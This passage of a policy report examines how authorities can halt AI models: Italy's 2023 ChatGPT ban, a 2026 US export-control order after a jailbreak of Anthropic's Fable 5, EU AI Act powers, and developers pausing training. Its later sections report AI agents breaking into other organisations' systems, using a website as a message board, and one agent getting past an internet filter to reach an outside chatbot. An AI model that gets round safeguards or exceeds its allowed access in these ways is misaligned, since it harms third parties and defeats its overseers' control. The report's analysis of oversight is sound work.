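Misusing the power once could also damage privacy regulators' ordinary work. Companies voluntarily show the DPC their unreleased products, and they would be less willing to do so if they thought the regulator might use a fault in a privacy notice to shut down a product for unrelated reasons.

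### Cordella and Gualdi on the Italian ban

Some academic critics of the Italian ban think the Garante applied the wrong kind of law to the technology. Gualdi and Cordella (2024) examined the ban as an exploratory case study in *Theorizing the regulation of generative AI* and judged it a "flawed regulatory endeavour". They think generative AI keeps changing while regulation is rigid, and that interventions will probably fall short of their aims until this tension is resolved.

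In the journal version, *Regulating generative AI*, Cordella and Gualdi (2024) argue that technology-neutral rules lead regulators to miss what is specific to generative AI. The GDPR, for example, applies the same articles to a paper filing system and a language model. They advise regulators to understand how the technology works and to regulate its use, which they think would better balance legal compliance against the technology's benefits.

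The best evidence that privacy law is a poor fit is probably the Garante's demand that OpenAI correct or erase false statements about people. That demand suits a database better than a language model, and OpenAI could meet it only in part.

But the Garante wanted several other things, and got most of them within three weeks. The later failures, over age verification and the information campaign, had little to do with how language models work. OpenAI could have verified ages with the tools gambling sites use. The Garante let the service return too early, and could have made the same mistake under a law written for AI.

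Technology-neutral rules also have the advantage of already existing when a new technology appears. The Garante acted four months after ChatGPT's release, when the EU had no AI law in force. Aloisi and De Stefano defended the order in *Social Europe* as a matter of fundamental values in a democracy, while experts and business leaders were calling for a pause in the development of these models. Not every critic wants rules tied to one technology. Diurni and Riccio (2023), in *The Italian Law Journal*, also concluded that the Italian investigation had exposed inadequate rules, but they asked for more flexible regulation built on transparency, risk assessment and explainability.

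Cordella and Gualdi's criticism applies more strongly to catastrophic risk than to privacy. A technology-neutral privacy law can protect people's data tolerably well even in a technology its drafters never imagined, because it regulates the data itself. But regulators can't use it to test for dangerous abilities, which it doesn't regulate. Cordella and Gualdi's advice to regulate use is also less helpful for catastrophic risk. Rules on how customers use a model would not stop someone who intends to break them, and would miss a model that only its developer runs unless they also covered the developer's own use.

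## Stops by other authorities: the US order on Claude Fable 5 and the EU AI Act

Data protection authorities have to justify a stop by a breach of privacy, whatever else a model can do. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce restricted two of Anthropic's models because it feared hostile users could use them for cyberattacks. It acted under export control law, which governs what US companies may send abroad. Two months later the European Commission gained powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act.

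### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable, which refused many requests related to hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations, for finding and repairing flaws in important software.

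Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) pieced together what followed from unnamed sources on both sides:

- On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about the jailbreak. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning.
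- Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and failed.
- At 1 p.m., according to the Anthropic source, the government phoned to give the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without further detail.
- At about 5:30 p.m. the letter arrived. Anthropic puts it at 5:21.
- By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

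The source close to Anthropic added that the company had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and that nobody had objected.

Axios attributed the letter to the White House, but a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). In the letter, a copy of which Bloomberg later obtained, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world and until further notice. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restriction, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report.

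Lutnick did not tell Anthropic to shut the models down, and US citizens could lawfully have kept using them. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying, and it later explained that it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Only Anthropic knows how hard it would have been to sort its users, but the explanation is plausible, since an internet address indicates a user's location, not nationality. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says that switching off the models for everyone may also have served a political purpose.

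### The dispute over the evidence

The two sides agree that Fable found software flaws it should have refused to look for. They disagree about how much that mattered.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar, gave the administration's account on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown how to reach Mythos's cyber abilities through the consumer model, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, so the government "reluctantly" imposed the control. Sacks thought a jailbreak that could help someone operate a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026).

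Anthropic replied that the technique exposed nothing special. In its own tests, eight models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could reproduce the one attack demonstration Fable had produced. On 12 June Anthropic mentioned only a few minor, already known flaws, then added on 30 June that in one case Fable had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

Some outsiders supported the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to Amazon's report. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter arguing that other models, including Chinese ones, could review code in much the same way, according to *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026). Moussouris's opinion is stronger evidence because she had read the report, but Anthropic had chosen her to review it. It is not known how many of the signatories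 had read it.

Anthropic had also weakened its own case by advertising Mythos-class models as unusually dangerous. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) points out that this is hard to reconcile with the claim that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Both could be true if, as Anthropic argues, the jailbreak unlocked only a small part of what the model can do, but nobody outside the company and the government has published a test of that argument.

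Jeffrey Kessler gave the fullest official account a month later, at a House committee hearing in July. Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risk of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter. Its account of the hearing includes none of the evaluation's findings.

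Semafor, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that the White House also feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. This fear may have contributed to the order. An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that officials had never raised it when they discussed the jailbreak.

### The new safeguard and the return

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick, while Amodei kept in the background to reduce friction. Officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns.

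US officials relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Lutnick confirmed this on X. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, but organisations outside the US that had been due to get Mythos were still waiting.

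In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. It reported that the classifier stops the technique Amazon had found in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the only source for both claims. The 99% figure also covers only the technique in the report, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would stop others.

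Moussouris had warned that the behaviour could not really be fixed and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic admitted that the fix, a new classifier, interrupts harmless coding more often, and within days some users were complaining that the model had got worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Anthropic also promised that when a future model advances the frontier in areas that matter to national security, the company will give government testers early access and lend them staff. It also promised to share information about serious jailbreaks quickly. Nothing published makes these commitments legally binding, but Lutnick's right to bring back the licence requirement gives Anthropic a reason to keep them.

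### Whether the order was lawful

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company privately that it needs a licence. It takes effect at once and requires no public consultation. BIS had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The legal argument behind the order seems to run:

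1. Commerce can require a licence for exports of sensitive technology.
2. Giving such technology to a foreign national inside the US counts as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export.
3. Letting a foreign national use a model over the internet gives him the technology.
4. So Anthropic needed a licence for every foreign user, wherever he was, and for its own foreign staff.

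The third step is the weak one. Fable's users receive answers, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein thinks the weights themselves would fit export law best, and that some dangerous answers might count as technology too. But he thinks it is far from clear that remote use is an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law was insufficient.

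Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself mean it has been released, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The essay adds that one regulation cited in the letter deals with military intelligence in listed countries, including China and Russia, whereas Lutnick's restriction also covered Canadians and Japanese.

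In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the factual and legal basis for the order. They also asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and the public, as they read the statute on emerging technologies to require. Kessler answered in July that no interagency review had taken place and that an "is informed" letter did not require one.

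No court ruled on whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had lost access, sued on 23 June to overturn it, according to The Next Web (2026), but dropped the case once the models were available again (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). The DPC's case against X had also ended without a ruling, because the company's concession made one unnecessary. A stop that lasts under three weeks will usually be over before a judge can decide whether it was legal.

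### Why Washington could stop the service everywhere

The US government can prosecute Anthropic's executives at home, since the company is American and they live in the US, while the Garante would have had to pursue OpenAI's managers in the US. The Commerce Department could also require a licence for every destination in the world, because export law concerns what leaves the country, whereas a European privacy authority's powers concern people in its own territory.

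The wording of each order also affected whether the company could comply by geoblocking. The Garante's order concerned people in Italy, so OpenAI could block Italian internet addresses and keep serving everyone else. Lutnick's order restricted access by nationality, which cannot be determined from an internet address. If he had listed particular countries, Anthropic could have geoblocked them and kept the models running for most of its users.

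Anthropic also obeyed an order after refusing a request. Officials spent Friday morning asking it to withdraw Fable, but it kept the model running, and its own source says it continued past the 90-minute deadline. It shut the models off less than five hours after receiving a letter that had legal force and carried penalties. OpenAI complied in 2023 mostly because it was willing to, whereas Anthropic complied even though it thought the government was wrong. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it other reasons to avoid a long fight with Washington.

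This power depends on where a developer is. The US government could not have done the same to DeepSeek, whose staff are in China and whose weights anyone can download. Even an American model can be stopped this way only while no one but the developer has a copy. British users lost the models through a decision their own government had no part in. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) notes that the episode reportedly renewed efforts in other countries to depend less on American technology.

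### The Italian and American orders compared

The table sets the two orders side by side. Both stopped a service that people were already using.

| | ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard to order | 10 days from the leak, 120 from the launch | 1 day from Amazon's call, 3 from the release |
| Order to compliance | 1–2 days | Under 5 hours |
| Compliance to lifting | 27–28 days | 18 days, with Fable back on day 19 |
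| Order to final judgment | 583 days to the Garante's decision; a court later annulled the fine | None |
| Who lost the service | Users in Italy | Every user of both models, though some US organisations got Mythos back after two weeks |
| Reasons given | Four faults, in a published order | None in the letter |
| Chance to respond | Afterwards, within 20 days | Phone calls beforehand, but no written evidence |
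| What kept running | ChatGPT elsewhere, and all training | Anthropic's other models, and all its training as far as anyone has reported |

Commerce acted sooner partly because Amazon had the expertise to test Fable and the contacts to alert the White House the same evening. Like the Garante's ten days, the one-day figure is little guide to how quickly regulators could halt models that only a developer's staff can use.

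Until 26 June, the American order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models. Rozenshtein notes that this could have shut out some of the researchers best placed to fix the fault. Because frontier developers employ many foreigners, export controls may restrict internal use more effectively than privacy law. But American staff could have kept using the models, and Lutnick's letter did not cover training new ones.

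### For and against the order

Critics objected most to the secrecy. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) criticized the government for not publishing the order, the reason for it, or its legal basis, which left other developers unsure whether they would face a similar order. Anthropic argued that no company could release a new model if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak. An official told Axios that rival models did not reach the bar set by Mythos, but nobody published what that bar was.

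Some critics also suspected a political motive. In February the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that events kept proving he was right to throw the company out. Kahn cites an unnamed source in Axios who thought Anthropic had made matters worse by asking Moussouris for a review, because the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat".

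Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes, and some evidence supports him. Officials asked for a fix before they imposed the control, and they lifted the control within three weeks. They also required OpenAI to give the government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before wider release, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, so Anthropic was not the only company they pressured. In August a federal judge ruled that one Pentagon designation violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, and in September an appeals court upheld another, but neither ruling concerned the Commerce Department. A political motive is possible but unproven, and a published explanation would have made the charge easier to test.

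The case for the order is mainly that officials had to decide quickly. An export lawyer's analysis, Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes a sweeping suspension as the cautious move, because officials can prevent the spread first and settle the technical argument later. This reasoning is sound if a mistaken stop does much less harm than a mistaken delay. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, agreed with the administration, which is slight evidence that the order was not purely partisan. He called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning", according to Steptoe.

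Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Amodei had argued for such a power only days before the letter, so his objection was to the procedure and the evidence. But a fair process takes time, and if the jailbreak had been as grave as Sacks believed, attackers could have kept using it during the hearings. The order would be easier to defend if Commerce had given its reasons within a few days of the shutdown. When the *Washington Post* covered the lawmakers' letter on 18 June, six days after the order, the government had still given no official explanation (Duncan 2026).

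Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was answering a question about the president's executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Developers that stay out of the scheme have seen from the order on Claude Fable 5 that the government can restrict a model.

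### What the AI Act lets the Commission do

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had a different set of powers, and its AI Office exercises most of them. They cover any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The table lists the main articles of the Act and the conditions attached to each.

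| Article | What it provides | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | The Commission can demand documents and information | A request stating its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| 92 | The AI Office can test the model, use outside experts and demand access | Insufficient information under Article 91, or a need to investigate systemic risk; in both cases the AI Office consults the board of member states |
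| 93 | The Commission can tell the company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate; an order to reduce a risk also needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 94 | The company gets reasons and a hearing | Applies before a measure, except in urgent cases |
| 101 | The Commission can fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | An intentional or negligent breach, and a chance to answer the preliminary findings |

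The Act uses the term "systemic risk" for the dangers of the most capable models, which could seriously harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Systemic risk is much closer to catastrophic risk than anything in the GDPR. The Commission could act because a model helps people build weapons, without having to find a fault in a privacy notice.

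Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can make a company reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model does not repeat that condition, so on a literal reading the harshest measures have a lower threshold. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires every measure to be proportionate.

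Before it imposes a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company, which can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Breaching those commitments would lead directly to a fine, unlike breaching the DPC's agreements on private messages.

Article 94 borrows its procedural rights from the EU's general law on product safety checks. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure, tell the company how to challenge it, and give it at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision. Lutnick's letter would not have met the first requirement, because it gave no grounds.

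If Amazon had taken its report on Fable to the EU's AI Office, and the Act's enforcement powers had already been in force, the Office could have demanded Anthropic's test results and access to the model, run its own tests, and then asked the Commission to restrict Fable. The hearing alone would have taken two weeks unless the Commission used the urgency exception. Under that exception the Commission could in principle have acted within days, but it has never tried to, and it would have had to defend the decision in the EU's courts with whatever evidence it had gathered by then. The Act sets no overall time limit for these steps.

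### Where an AI Act stop would apply

Under Article 93, the Commission could make Anthropic withdraw Fable from the EU's 27 countries, but Anthropic could go on serving the US, Britain and India. Users in the EU could try to keep access through a VPN, as Italians did in 2023. A recall would mean disabling a model that customers already use, which is possible only if the model runs on the developer's servers.

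The maximum fine under the AI Act is also lower than under the GDPR. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, it is €600 million under Article 101, against €800 million for ignoring a limitation order. The Commission's advantage is that one decision covers the whole Union, without a lead authority, objections from other regulators or a three-month limit.

The AI Act mostly does not cover developers' internal use of their models. Article 2 exempts research and testing before release, and the preamble says the Act's duties should not cover a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that this second exception does not apply to a developer whose unreleased model writes much of the code for a product it sells in Europe, but nobody has tested that argument. The Commission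 would have very little basis for acting against a developer that used an unreleased model only for research in California.

### The first requests and the talk of recall

The AI Office used its powers for the first time on 29 August, 27 days after it got them. Mondaq describes two sets of formal requests for information. The first covered safety, security and outside evaluation. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that it went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Refusing to answer, or giving a misleading answer, can itself lead to a fine.

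According to Agence Europe, the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet talking to the AI Office informally. The Commission would not confirm whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), but Euronews has reported that both had received one.

On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its agents had used an Austrian website as a message board. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI's managers had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company admitted it publicly, but the Commission would not disclose when it had received the report. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

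On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, whether the Act was of any use against such incidents. He replied that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", but did not announce a case. Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall in connection with actual incidents, but thinks one unlikely. Until then, the formal steps had been requests for information, which companies answer while their models keep running.

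Staffing is another reason for caution. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That may be enough to examine one suspicious model closely, especially with help from ENISA and hired experts, but the unit would be stretched if several developers had serious incidents in the same month, as happened that summer.

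### When developers stopped their own training

Neither the US order nor any European order has stopped a training run. The developers stopped training runs themselves in August and September 2026, after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare its latest models for release. The pause was for two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability.

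OpenAI went further in September. On the 20th an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a pause on all other training, testing and running of its most capable models wherever they could use tools such as a web browser. It promised to resume only when it had better safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

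These pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop training without wrecking its work, because developers save copies of a model as training proceeds and can resume roughly where they left off. A company competing at the frontier was also willing to lose some weeks, at least just after an embarrassing incident with its own systems. But the evidence for how much stopped comes from the companies, and most of the pauses covered only certain kinds of training.

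A regulator trying to compel the same pause would lack most of OpenAI's advantages. OpenAI knew which run had gone wrong because its own staff were watching it. It chose what to pause, decided when its safeguards were good enough, and needed nobody's permission to restart. A regulator would first have to learn that the run existed, then find a law that covers training, and then verify from outside that the run had stopped. The Commission's powers over models mostly begin when the models reach the market, and Kessler spoke only of limiting their "dissemination". A company that disagreed could also move the work to another data centre or describe it as a different project.

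The motive would also differ. OpenAI paused because its managers thought continuing was too risky or would look too reckless. If only a regulator saw the danger, managers would see no reason to stop, and they might refuse, as Anthropic did when asked to withdraw Fable. Commerce overcame that refusal because it could make a legal threat and because anyone could check whether the service was gone by trying to log in. But only the company's own staff would know whether a training run had stopped.
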